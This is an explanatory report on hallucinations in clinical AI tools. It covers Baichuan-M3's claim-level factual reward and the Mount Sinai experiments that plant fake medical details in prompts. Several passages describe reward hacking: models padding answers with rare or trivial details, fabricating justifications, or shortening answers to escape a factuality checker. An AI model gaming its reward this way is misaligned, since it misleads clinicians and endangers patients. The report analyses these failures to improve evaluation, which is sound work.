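# Whether hallucinations can be trained out of clinical AI tools, and whether any model can be immune to them

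## What counts as a hallucination in a clinical tool

Hospitals, general practices and patients use software built on large language models to write clinical notes, summarise medical records and answer medical questions. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The text usually reads well, but it sometimes contains hallucinations, which are statements that are wrong or that nothing in the consultation, the patient's record or the medical literature supports. For example, a clinical note may list an allergy the patient does not have or a dose that nobody prescribed. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, consider these errors harder to detect than hallucinations on everyday subjects, because the wording sounds clinically valid and a reader may need specialist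 knowledge to see the mistake.

Developers have tried to reduce hallucinations by changing how they train models, what material they give the models, and who or what checks the output. Theorists have proved results about whether a model could be free of hallucinations.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A short clinical note takes several hundred such steps. In an example from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, "Instead of turning left, she turned" could plausibly continue with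 "right", "around" or "back". Because the choice is usually partly random, the same request can produce different answers.

A language model always produces a next token, even when its input doesn't support any particular one. If a recording turns to noise just after a patient begins to name an allergy, the model will still assign a relatively high probability to the names of common drugs.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over text, much of it from the web, and at each position compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 1.6 when p is 0.2 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. Training shifts the weights to lower the total penalty over trillions of tokens. The penalty does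 not measure whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that even error-free text would leave a model producing some errors. Pretraining data also have a cutoff date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with data ending in September 2024, so its pretraining could not cover a drug warning issued in between.

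Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. One form of it, fine-tuning, repeats the next-token exercise on a much smaller and better dataset, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains. For a medical product, that dataset might be thousands of consultations paired with good notes. Fine-tuning changes the form of the output and can add medical content, but the penalty still measures only how closely the model reproduces the examples.

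In reinforcement learning, the model generates complete outputs, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, without needing example answers to copy. The grades can come from people's rankings, from a second model that imitates those rankings, or from an automatic check of the facts. The developer can therefore penalise a false claim directly or reward an admission of ignorance. But training is just as effective when the score is badly chosen, so if graders prefer long, confident answers, the model will produce more of them.

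### The clinical products

An AI scribe uses speech recognition to transcribe a consultation, then a language model to draft the clinical note from the transcript. *For the record*, a 2026 review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, treats these as different tasks. Transcription aims to capture what people said faithfully, whereas writing the note means selecting what is clinically relevant. The clinician should read, correct and sign the draft.

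Other tools work from a patient's existing record. They summarize years of entries, draft a discharge letter, or find the date of the last scan. One drafts rehabilitation discharge summaries at a 290-bed Japanese hospital. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026) reports that reviewers there found 19 hallucinations and judged ten serious enough to affect diagnosis or management.

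A third group of tools answers medical questions from clinicians or patients. Some answer from the model's weights alone, while others first retrieve guidelines or research papers and answer from those. Software that checks prescriptions for wrong doses and dangerous combinations is similar because it too has to be right about drugs in general as well as about one patient.

A scribe's draft should be based on the consultation, a summary on the record, and a medical answer on accepted evidence. More generally, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) requires anyone who alleges a hallucination to specify the reference that determines what is true, the part of it available to the model, and a rule for resolving conflicts. In a clinic, for example, the record might list a penicillin allergy that the patient denies having.

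### Unsupported statements, false statements and omissions

In this report, a hallucination is a statement by a generative model that reads as fact but is false or unsupported by the material it should be based on. A statement can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other.

One kind of hallucination is an unsupported statement, which is one that a given source, such as a transcript or a patient record, does not back up. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial scribes and found that two of them had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note contained an examination section describing the rash. The description may be accurate, but it is unsupported because nobody examined the patient, and the next doctor to open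 the record will believe that a colleague saw the rash.

When a tool's output is judged against the world or accepted medical evidence, a false statement counts as a hallucination. Kim, Jeong and colleagues reproduce an example in which a model was asked about a woman who was 28 weeks pregnant and had suspected Lyme disease. The model recommended tetracycline, an antibiotic that doctors generally avoid in pregnancy, when amoxicillin would have been safe and effective.

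A note can also be faithful to the consultation but wrong about the patient's treatment. For example, a patient might misremember a dose as 50 mg when the box says 5 mg, and the scribe writes down 50 mg.

An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the output leaves out. In one consultation from the scribe audit, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and not the patient's allergy status. Omissions need a separate count because a tool that writes less will tend to invent less and leave out more. In 2024, Wael Salloum of the clinical AI company Mendel told MDedge, a medical news site, about a summary that listed "no known drug allergies" for a patient who had them. That line is a dangerous false statement, whereas a blank would have been an omission.

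It can be hard to judge whether a claim in a clinical note is unsupported, because a good note contains conclusions that nobody spoke aloud. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into five tiers. If a patient reports burning upper abdominal pain and takes antacids, it accepts "likely peptic ulcer disease" as a supported inference. It counts a family history of diabetes as a hallucination if the patient reported no family history. Accepting reasonable inferences lowered the measured hallucination rate on the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. The work comes from a vendor, Augnito, which has an interest in the lower figure, although human annotators found a similar rate, 10.4%.

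An AI scribe should not add a symptom that no one mentioned in the consultation, but an answer to a general medical question may contain correct details that the reference answer lacks. The auditing rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) therefore exempt such details and count as hallucinations only claims that contradict the reference, contradict themselves or get a checkable fact wrong.

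### Abstention and calibration

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. In a chatbot, it is a sentence such as "I am not sure". In a clinical note, it can be a blank field or the words "not mentioned".

An abstention is not a hallucination, but researchers have often not separated the two. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be separate categories, but only four said their own work had separated them. Some published error rates may therefore include answers in which the model expressed doubt.

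How much abstention matters is visible in two models that OpenAI compared on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini gets slightly more questions right than the newer model, but nearly three times as many wrong. The gap in errors is smaller if we count only the questions each model attempted. The newer model got 54% of those wrong, and o4-mini got 76% wrong. Most of the improvement came from leaving more questions unanswered.

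A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they are correct. For example, four in five of the statements it gives an 80% probability are correct. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model without any information about a stranger's birthday can be perfectly calibrated by assigning 1/365 to each date, yet it would almost always be wrong if it had to name one. Calibration is useful for deciding when a tool should abstain. If a calibrated tool answers only when its probability is at least 95%, no more than about one in twenty of its answers should be wrong, but it will leave the other questions unanswered.

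### Why hallucination rates are hard to compare

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The studies differ in the models and tasks they tested and in what they counted as a hallucination.

The low figure matches a result in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by employees of the scribe company Tortus. Doctors read 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, an average of 29 per note, and marked 191 sentences (1.47%) as hallucinations. The share of notes affected depends on how those sentences were distributed. If each was in a different note, 42% of notes would contain a hallucination; if they fell at random, about 35% would; if they clustered in a few notes, far fewer would. Fox and colleagues report at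 least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes, which may not be worse than 1.47% of sentences because it counts notes and includes omissions. The strictness of the reviewers can also change such a figure severalfold on identical notes.

Percentages can also mislead when comparing hallucinations with omissions. Asgari and colleagues counted omissions as a share of sentences in the transcript and found 1,712 among 49,590, or 3.45%. By percentage, omissions seem a little more than twice as common as hallucinations, but each note had an average of 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations, a ninefold difference.

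Even a rate per note depends on how many unsupported claims a note can contain before it counts as affected. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (2026) splits each note into single claims and reports both the average share of unsupported claims and the share of affected notes. A note fails the paper's strict threshold if any claim is unsupported, but passes the relaxed one if at least 95% of its claims are supported. A note with one invented claim out of 25 therefore fails the strict threshold and passes the relaxed one, even if the invented claim is a drug allergy.

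Hallucination rates per answer vary with the length of the answer, and it is often unclear what counts as one answer. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) describes a test in which a model raised 101 alerts on 213 outpatient prescriptions. Forty-two of the alerts were hallucinations, each on a different prescription, so the rate was 20% of prescriptions or 42% of alerts. A manager interested in patients might quote the lower rate, but the pharmacist who has to read the alerts would care more about the higher one.

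### Where one can intervene

Between the first day of training and the moment someone acts on the output, there are five points at which people can do something about hallucinations:

- Training. Developers can improve the data, fine-tune on medical examples, or use reinforcement learning to penalise false claims. A hospital that buys access to a finished model usually has little control over this.
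- Instructions. The product places standing text ahead of the transcript or question, for instance an order to write "not mentioned" wherever the consultation gives no information. This costs little and leaves the weights alone.
- Retrieval. Software fetches documents or record entries and gives them to the model to answer from. In the prescription test, supplying knowledge from the drugs' package inserts cut the number of affected prescriptions from 42 to 10. Eight of the remaining ten errors concerned interactions between drugs.
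- Checking the draft. A checker, meaning a second program or model, tests the draft against its source before anyone relies on it.
- Human review. A clinician reads the output and corrects it, and in the case of a note also signs it.

Which of these remedies helps depends partly on the error. Kim, Gal and colleagues repeated questions that a model had got wrong, changing the wording and settings but adding no information. Some errors disappeared with at least one rewording, and existing remedies worked far better on these than on errors that persisted in every version. Better instructions may be enough to fix errors that rewording can remove, but persistent errors probably call for retrieval or further training, and even outside knowledge did not always correct them.

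Hallucination rates for drafts and for signed notes also measure different things, even when both come from the same product. Training, instructions and retrieval affect how many hallucinations appear in the draft, while checkers and clinicians can only remove those already there.

Experiments can show how far training can lower the hallucination rate for a given clinical tool, task and way of counting. They cannot settle whether any model can be immune, because immunity means a rate of exactly zero. If reviewers read 450 notes and find no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as about one note in 150, by the usual 95% standard. Ruling hallucinations out, or proving that some must remain, takes an argument that covers every input a model might receive.

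## Training a medical model against false claims: Baichuan-M3

Developers first tried to make language models more reliable in medicine by training general models further on biomedical text. From 2023 onwards, research groups built models such as Meditron and Med-Alpaca this way, hoping that a model with more medical knowledge would invent fewer facts.

In 2025, Kim, Jeong and colleagues compared 11 general and medical models on seven tasks. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones, so the medical models hallucinated about twice as often. The two groups also differed in other ways, so this does not prove that medical training made any model worse. In the first version of the paper, the medical models included Meditron and Med-Alpaca, both from 2023, while the general ones included newer commercial models such as o3-mini.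 A fair test would compare the same model with and without medical training. But the figures show that medical training did not make up for a weaker starting model.

Asking a model to reason step by step before answering helped more reliably and needs no further training. It reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons and raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 87.6% to over 97%.

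Physicians then examined the errors that remained on tasks based on case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which models had to put clinical events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. The physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than missing knowledge. Even the newest models in the study date from 2025 and are several generations old by the end of 2026.

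In a test described by HLTH (2026), a health-industry events company, a patient takes enalapril, a blood-pressure drug known for causing a dry cough, but her cough began before the first dose. Several models blamed the drug anyway, and some advised stopping it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so after correctly stating that the cough came first. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* attributes the error to a familiar pattern outweighing the order of events. Training on more medical text would probably not have helped, since models learn the association between enalapril and coughing from that text.

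### Training on preferences

Preference training directly penalises bad answers, whereas fine-tuning only shows a model good ones to copy. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same question, with a judgement of which is better, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The weakness is that people often prefer fluent, confident answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who prefers an elaborate sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra" as the answer to a question about Australia's capital.

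They start from a common method called direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, DPO calculates a margin m, which measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than it did before training. The penalty is −log σ(βm), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β is a constant. As m grows, the penalty approaches zero and the pair stops influencing the model.

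Chaduvula and colleagues make two changes. They label every answer as factual or hallucinated, and swap the preferred and rejected answers if only the preferred one is hallucinated. Then, for each pair with one factual and one hallucinated answer, they subtract λ from m, where λ is 100 in the main experiments. The model must therefore favour the factual answer much more strongly before the penalty disappears.

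They tested this on seven small open models with general questions, not medical ones. Ordinary DPO often made hallucinations more common. In Qwen2-7B, for example, it raised the rate from 18.2% to 23.8% of answers, whereas the modified method lowered it to 8.2%. The largest improvement was in Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% to 8.4%. However, the modified method raised Gemma-2-2B's rate from 9.8% to 11.6%, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement over the original models is too strong.

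GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so some of the improvement may reflect a closer match to its judgments. On TruthfulQA, an outside test about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% in one multiple-choice format, which suggests that at least part of the gain is real.

The method gives each answer a single label. That works for a short answer, such as the capital of Australia, but a detailed medical answer can contain dozens of claims with only one wrong, and the label doesn't identify which claim that is.

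### How Baichuan scored each answer

Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, trained its medical model M3 with a reward based on individual claims. Its report, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), calls the method fact-aware reinforcement learning. The company had trained the previous model, M2, mainly with checklists of what a good answer should contain. Once M2 met the common criteria, it tended to gain extra points by adding rarer clinical details, which increased the risk of hallucinations.

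M3 still earns a reward for a useful answer. A second language model checks the answer against each item on a checklist. Each item has a weight between −10 and 10, negative for things an answer should not do, and the software scales the total to a usefulness score between 0 and 1. Fact-aware training then adds a separate penalty for false or doubtful claims.

The software first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. For example, "It can cause a cough, so tell your doctor if you develop one" would become something like "Enalapril can cause a cough". It discards fragments that are too vague to check, removes repetitions and ignores wrong options that the model only repeats from a multiple-choice question. GPT-5 does this well but too slowly for training, so Baichuan trained a much smaller model to imitate it.

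A checker then searches clinical guidelines and other medical sources for evidence about each claim. It can search several times before labelling the claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. One round of training can produce thousands of claims, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them when the same or a very similar claim comes up. This eliminates about 85% of the searches.

The software then combines the verdicts into a factual penalty. It groups claims that mean nearly the same thing, keeps one from each group, and weights it by how closely it resembles a sentence in the answer. The penalty is the total weight of the refuted and uncertain claims divided by the total weight of all the claims kept. For example, if an answer contains four claims with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.9/2.8, or 0.32, if only the first is refuted, and 0.18 if only the last is.

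Baichuan intended the weights to penalize errors in core statements more heavily than errors in marginal ones. But resemblance to a sentence is a poor measure of clinical importance, because a trivial fact may get a high weight if it has a sentence to itself.

Finally, the system subtracts the penalty from the usefulness score. Simply subtracting it in full would encourage the model to give short, cautious answers, so Baichuan multiplies the penalty by a factor that depends on how useful the answer is:

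total reward = usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (usefulness − 0.85)))

The factor λ is close to 0 when usefulness is below 0.75, exactly 0.5 at 0.85, and close to 1 above 0.95. The model can therefore learn to give useful answers before the penalty for factual errors becomes large.

As a side effect, a less useful answer can score higher than a more useful one with the same proportion of errors. With the penalty of 0.32 from the example, an answer with a usefulness of 0.95 gets a total reward of 0.63, while an answer with a usefulness of 0.70 keeps its full 0.70. With a penalty of 0.05, the rewards are 0.90 and 0.70, so the more useful answer scores higher. The problem should therefore matter less as errors become rarer.

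### The comparison with and without the penalty

Baichuan tested M3 on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. It used its claim checker to look for hallucinations in the answers. The comparison model was also trained with reinforcement learning to give useful answers, but without the penalty for false claims.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Weighted rate |
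|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 without the factual penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |
| M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |

Baichuan's formula for the weighted rate counts each uncertain claim as half a hallucination. The company publishes the 3.5% rate for M3, and the other weighted rates are calculated with the same formula.

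Training Baichuan-M3 with the factual penalty cut refuted claims by 48% and uncertain claims by 43%, while its HealthBench score fell by only 1.1 points. This is much better evidence about the effect of training than the comparison between general and medical models, because the two versions of M3 differ mainly in the penalty.

GPT-5.2-High, which OpenAI did not build specifically for medicine, performs at a similar level to M3. It has a slightly lower share of refuted claims, but M3 has a lower weighted rate because a smaller share of its claims are uncertain.

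These rates are shares of claims, and each answer contains many. When Baichuan tested its claim splitter, the small model split each answer into about 47 claims on average. If the HealthBench answers are similar, a rate of 2.45% means a little more than one refuted claim per answer, compared with about two without the penalty.

A further experiment shows how the rates developed during training. Baichuan started from one partly trained model and continued in three ways:

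- With a reward for usefulness alone, the HealthBench score rose to about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the hallucination rate also rose, to about 8%.
- With a fixed penalty for hallucinations, the hallucination rate fell, but the HealthBench score dropped sharply.
- With the weighted and adjustable penalty, the hallucination rate fell to about 3.5% and the HealthBench score stayed near 0.665.

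Ordinary reinforcement learning had therefore made the problem worse, and part of the benefit of the factual penalty lies in preventing that damage.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) found the same pattern in a different kind of system, a model with 7 billion parameters that looks up evidence before answering medical questions. Rewarding the model only for correct answers raised the share of fabricated justifications from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model learned to pick the right answer and support it with reasons that the retrieved evidence did not contain. When the reward also depended on whether the evidence supported the justification, fabrication fell to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy. A model twice the size gave similar results, but the method has not been tested on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

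The reward in *MedAgent-R1* can ensure that a justification matches the evidence, but not that the evidence influenced the decision. A model could choose a diagnosis because of a familiar pattern and then find a passage to support it.

### Which errors remain

A model can make a false claim even when its weights contain the right information. It may give the correct maximum dose of a drug when asked directly, then get it wrong in the middle of a long answer. Training that changes how the model writes could fix such an error. If the weights also contain the error, the model needs new information.

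Baichuan tried to separate these cases with knowledge probes, which compare a claim in an answer with what the model's weights indicate about the same fact. The claim can agree with the weights, partly disagree, or contradict them. Among supported claims, 88.3% agreed with the weights. Among refuted claims, 44.9% did, a higher share than before fact-aware training.

Baichuan calls a refuted claim that is consistent with the model's weights an "honest error". The share of honest errors can rise without the model making more of them, if training mainly removes errors that conflict with the weights. Baichuan interprets the higher share this way, and thinks fact-aware training added little new knowledge and mostly taught the model to stay within the knowledge it already had.

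Only 44.9% of the refuted claims were honest errors, so the report is wrong to describe the remaining hallucinations as "predominantly" honest errors. In the other 55.1%, what the model wrote conflicted at least partly with the information in its weights. Honest errors made up about 1.1% of all M3's claims, and other refuted statements made up about 1.35%. If the probes are accurate, more training of the same kind could still reduce the other refuted statements but would do little about the honest errors.

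The probes are also poorly matched to the errors found in the physician audit by Kim and colleagues, which attributed most remaining errors to reasoning. Each probe tests one fact, so it can show whether the model has the right information about enalapril and coughing, but it is less suited to showing whether the model has understood that a particular patient's cough began before the treatment.

### Training and testing with the same checker

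The main weakness in Baichuan's evidence is that the company used essentially the same checker to train M3 and to measure the result. If the checker wrongly accepts a certain type of false claim, training will not discourage that type and the test will not count it, so the measured hallucination rate could fall further than the true rate. *Baichuan-M3* reports no physician review of the checker's verdicts, which would be the simplest way to find out whether this happened.

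Baichuan checked claims more strictly in testing than in training. For the test, it used GPT-5 to split the answers into claims and searched for fresh evidence instead of reusing stored verdicts. The small claim splitter used in training found only 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, so more than a quarter of them never reached the checker. Nearly half of the claims it produced were absent from GPT-5's list.

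Reusing verdicts is riskier in medicine than in most other fields. Baichuan acknowledges that the system may treat two claims as equivalent when they differ slightly in dosage. It could then apply a verdict about a 5 mg dose to a 50 mg dose. The company says that its weighting step deals with this, but that step also groups claims by similarity of meaning, so it could make the same mistake.

Splitting an answer into separate claims also makes some errors harder to catch. "Enalapril can cause a dry cough" is true, and any guideline will support it. The error in the cough test is applying that fact to a patient whose cough began before they took the drug. Baichuan wants its test to catch correct knowledge applied in the wrong context, but it also requires each claim to make sense without that context. A claim such as "this patient's cough is due to enalapril" is difficult to check against a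 guideline. The method may therefore work better on errors of medical fact than on the causal and temporal errors that Kim and colleagues' physicians found most often.

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) studied what happens when a medical checker's verdicts become the reward. The paper points out that a biased checker only makes measurements less accurate when used for evaluation, but changes what the model learns when used for training. When the reward for passing the check was strong, and only then, the model first gave extremely short answers, then avoided searching for evidence, and finally stopped producing normal language. This supports Baichuan's decision to limit the penalty.

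A checker that derived its verdicts from a general language model's probabilities stopped giving a useful signal, while classifiers made for medical text kept working on the same claims and evidence.

### Scoring well by saying less

Medical answers, like clinical notes, can avoid false claims by leaving things out. An answer of only "please see a doctor" contains almost nothing to refute. Baichuan penalizes uncertain claims as heavily as refuted ones, which further encourages the model to leave out anything that is hard to verify.

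The HealthBench results make drastic shortening unlikely, because the scoring criteria reward complete answers and M3 lost only 1.1 points. But halving the hallucination rate doesn't require a large change in length. In an answer with 47 claims, of which about two are false, removing one false claim is enough. Removing only that claim improves the answer, but the model may also remove true claims that the training system has trouble distinguishing from false ones, such as a rare but dangerous side effect.

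A count of the relevant facts missing from the answers would show whether this happened, and the average number of claims per answer would also help, but Baichuan reports neither. The HealthBench score is only a rough substitute because it combines completeness with accuracy, communication and other qualities.

Baichuan recognised that a model can also lower its hallucination rate by adding many true but unimportant statements, so that the false ones make up a smaller share. Grouping similar claims prevents the model from gaining anything by repeating itself, but the model can still add different true statements, which increase the total by which the penalty is divided. In the earlier example, adding four true claims with a combined weight of 2.8 would cut the penalty from 0.32 to 0.16.

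Answer length also affects the HealthBench score, and newer results adjust for it. The website LLM Reference lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 31.1 on the difficult part of HealthBench before adjustment and 33.1 after, and its answers average 1,751 characters. M3 scored 44.4 on the same part, but the two models are hard to compare without knowing how long M3's answers were.

*G-CARL* (2026), which trains models to explain medical reports to patients, includes completeness in its factual reward. It checks claims against drug labels, textbooks and clinical guidelines. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of claims that are valid, and coverage, which measures how much the answer includes (2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)). An answer with perfect precision but a coverage of only 0.2 scores 0.33, while one with a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.8 scores 0.85.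 A model therefore cannot get a high score by making one safe statement, although the score still depends on how accurately the checker identifies valid claims.

### Baichuan's later models

Baichuan announced M3 Plus in January 2026. It combines M3 with a system that looks up medical evidence and links each conclusion to a paragraph in the original research. The company claims a hallucination rate of 2.6%, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model M3 Plus with "Evidence Anchoring" Technology* (2026).

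The full successor, M4, followed in June. It has a new reward that scores key parts of a consultation separately, along with long-term patient records and tools for finding evidence. *Baichuan-M4* (2026) gives M4's hallucination rate as 3.3%, compared with 3.5% for M3, but does not explain how Baichuan ran the test or which change lowered the rate. If the test is the same as before, these changes together lowered the rate by only two claims in a thousand. By contrast, on a test of memory in long clinical conversations, M4 scored 86.9 and M3 scored 65.8.

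The three rates may not be comparable, but if they are, adding evidence to M3 reduced hallucinations more than developing the next model did. That would fit the knowledge probe results, since retrieval can supply facts missing from the weights.

M4's training also guards against saying too little. The model can earn a reward for a shorter consultation only if the medical quality is high enough. Without this condition, it could save time by leaving out important questions about the patient's history.

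Baichuan calls M4 "clinical-grade", by which it means suitable for use under a physician's supervision in controlled settings. The company warns that the model may give inappropriate advice about drug interactions, allergies or doses, and that a cited source may not fully support the conclusion. Baichuan says licensed clinicians must review everything M4 produces about medication.

### General models at the end of 2026

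Most people who ask an AI model about their health use a general-purpose one. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Using automated monitors, OpenAI found that the share of health answers with at least one possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months.

This figure comes from real use, on a much larger scale than any benchmark. But OpenAI does not give the rate before or after the change. A 71% fall could be from 10% of answers to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. The monitors are also OpenAI's own, and they can miss errors or flag correct statements.

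OpenAI attributes its progress in health to more capable models and to the work of physicians, who have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers. It does not say how much of the progress came from training against false claims. In a separate comparison, physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The criteria included completeness and communication as well as accuracy, so the result is not a hallucination rate. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on August 6, according to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

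Anthropic also describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, though this refers to the model's general behaviour, not medicine specifically.

A model's measured hallucination rate can vary greatly with the questions and the checker. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access found errors in 0.8% of claims, and 5.8% of answers contained at least one major error. Baichuan's checker refuted 2.37% of the claims that GPT-5.2-High made on HealthBench, about three times the 0.8% rate. Medical questions may be harder, or Baichuan's checker may be stricter.

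Questions about obscure facts produce far higher rates. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, an October 2025 version of GPT-5 got 44% of SimpleQA questions right and 52% wrong, so it left only about 4% unanswered. Scoring that gives no credit for admitting ignorance encourages such guessing.

The newest health scores are not hallucination rates either. LLM Reference lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a version of the test with more realistic clinical tasks, and warns against comparing this with Anthropic's results because the scoring differs. Even a developer's own scores can change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and corrected the model's HealthBench results on September 22 because it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly.

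## False details planted in the question: the Mount Sinai experiments

Baichuan's training penalised false claims in answers to ordinary questions. In a clinic, the question itself can also contain a false detail. A referral letter may misspell a drug, speech recognition may turn a real test into one that doesn't exist, or a patient may ask about a disease that someone on a forum made up. A safe tool should point out the error, or at least not elaborate on it.

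Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York test this by planting false details. This makes scoring easier, because any confident description of a disease the researchers invented is a hallucination.

### Invented tests, signs and diseases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the first of these experiments in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Chatbots Often Spread Medical Falsehoods, Study Finds* (2025), they wrote 300 clinical scenarios, each containing one fake test, symptom or condition. They gave the scenarios to six language models, first without guidance and then with a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate. They counted an answer as a failure if it accepted the fake detail or elaborated on it.

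In a made-up example, a 45-year-old woman has a fever, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and "a positive Dellmore sign", which does not exist. An answer passes if it describes the sign as unfamiliar and is based on the pain and fever. It fails if it explains that a positive Dellmore sign indicates an inflamed gallbladder. The failing answer might still recommend the right scan, because the real symptoms also point to the gallbladder. The failure rate therefore measures how often models treat invented details as real, not how often they would mismanage the patient.

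The average failure rate was 65.9% by default and 44.2% with the reminder, according to the software vendor Respan. The worst rate was 83% (Medical Economics, 2025). In Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a senior author said that the reminder cut errors "nearly in half". Based on the average rates, it cut them by a third, from about 198 in 300 scenarios to about 133.

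Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, did not help. This is unsurprising, because lowering the temperature makes the likelier continuation even more likely, and in these scenarios the likelier continuation was usually the wrong one. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. Suppose a model gives 60% to a word that leads to accepting the invented detail and 40% to a word that leads to questioning it. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises the 60% to 69%. At a temperature of zero, the model accepts the detail every time. Doubling the temperature only lowers the 60% to 55%.

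### The test on GPT-5

In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues ran the planted-detail test on GPT-5. The model adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. The study first appeared as a preprint, and Respan lists it as published in *npj Digital Medicine* (2026).

Respan concludes that hallucination did not disappear with larger models. That is true of the default setting, but Respan's summary omits the other main result, that a single mitigation prompt reduced GPT-5's failure rate to 7.67%. If the test again used 300 scenarios, failures fell from 195 to 23.

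The prompt did not change GPT-5's weights or give it a list of real diseases, so in most of the scenarios the model could already treat the invented detail as doubtful but did not do so by default. This is much more encouraging than the result for the first six models, which on average still failed on two-thirds of the scenarios they had failed on before, assuming the reminder caused no new failures.

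A warning could also work by making a model suspicious of everything unfamiliar. GPT-5 might then reject the Dellmore sign but also question a real, rare syndrome. The failure rate on invented terms would not show this, so the test needs real rare terms as well. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a general rather than medical study, measured both errors in a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, and refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions. Two other small models, a Gemma and a Llama, invented answers to about 26% and 13% of the false-premise questions. Small models can therefore do much better than this one, and since it refused so few ordinary questions, its developers had a lot of room to make it more cautious.

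In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained an invented detail, such as a bracket system, a journal or a treatment protocol. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained some kind of hallucination, most often a citation that the researchers could not verify, but only 13.0% contained an error that could change a treatment decision. Across the models, the first rate ranged from 73% to 100%, and the second from 10% to 16%. The researchers devised the severity scale themselves, and other dentists might classify the errors differently. Even so, readers can infer little about danger from a high failure rate in a planted-detail test unless they know what the researchers planted.

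### False advice in a discharge note

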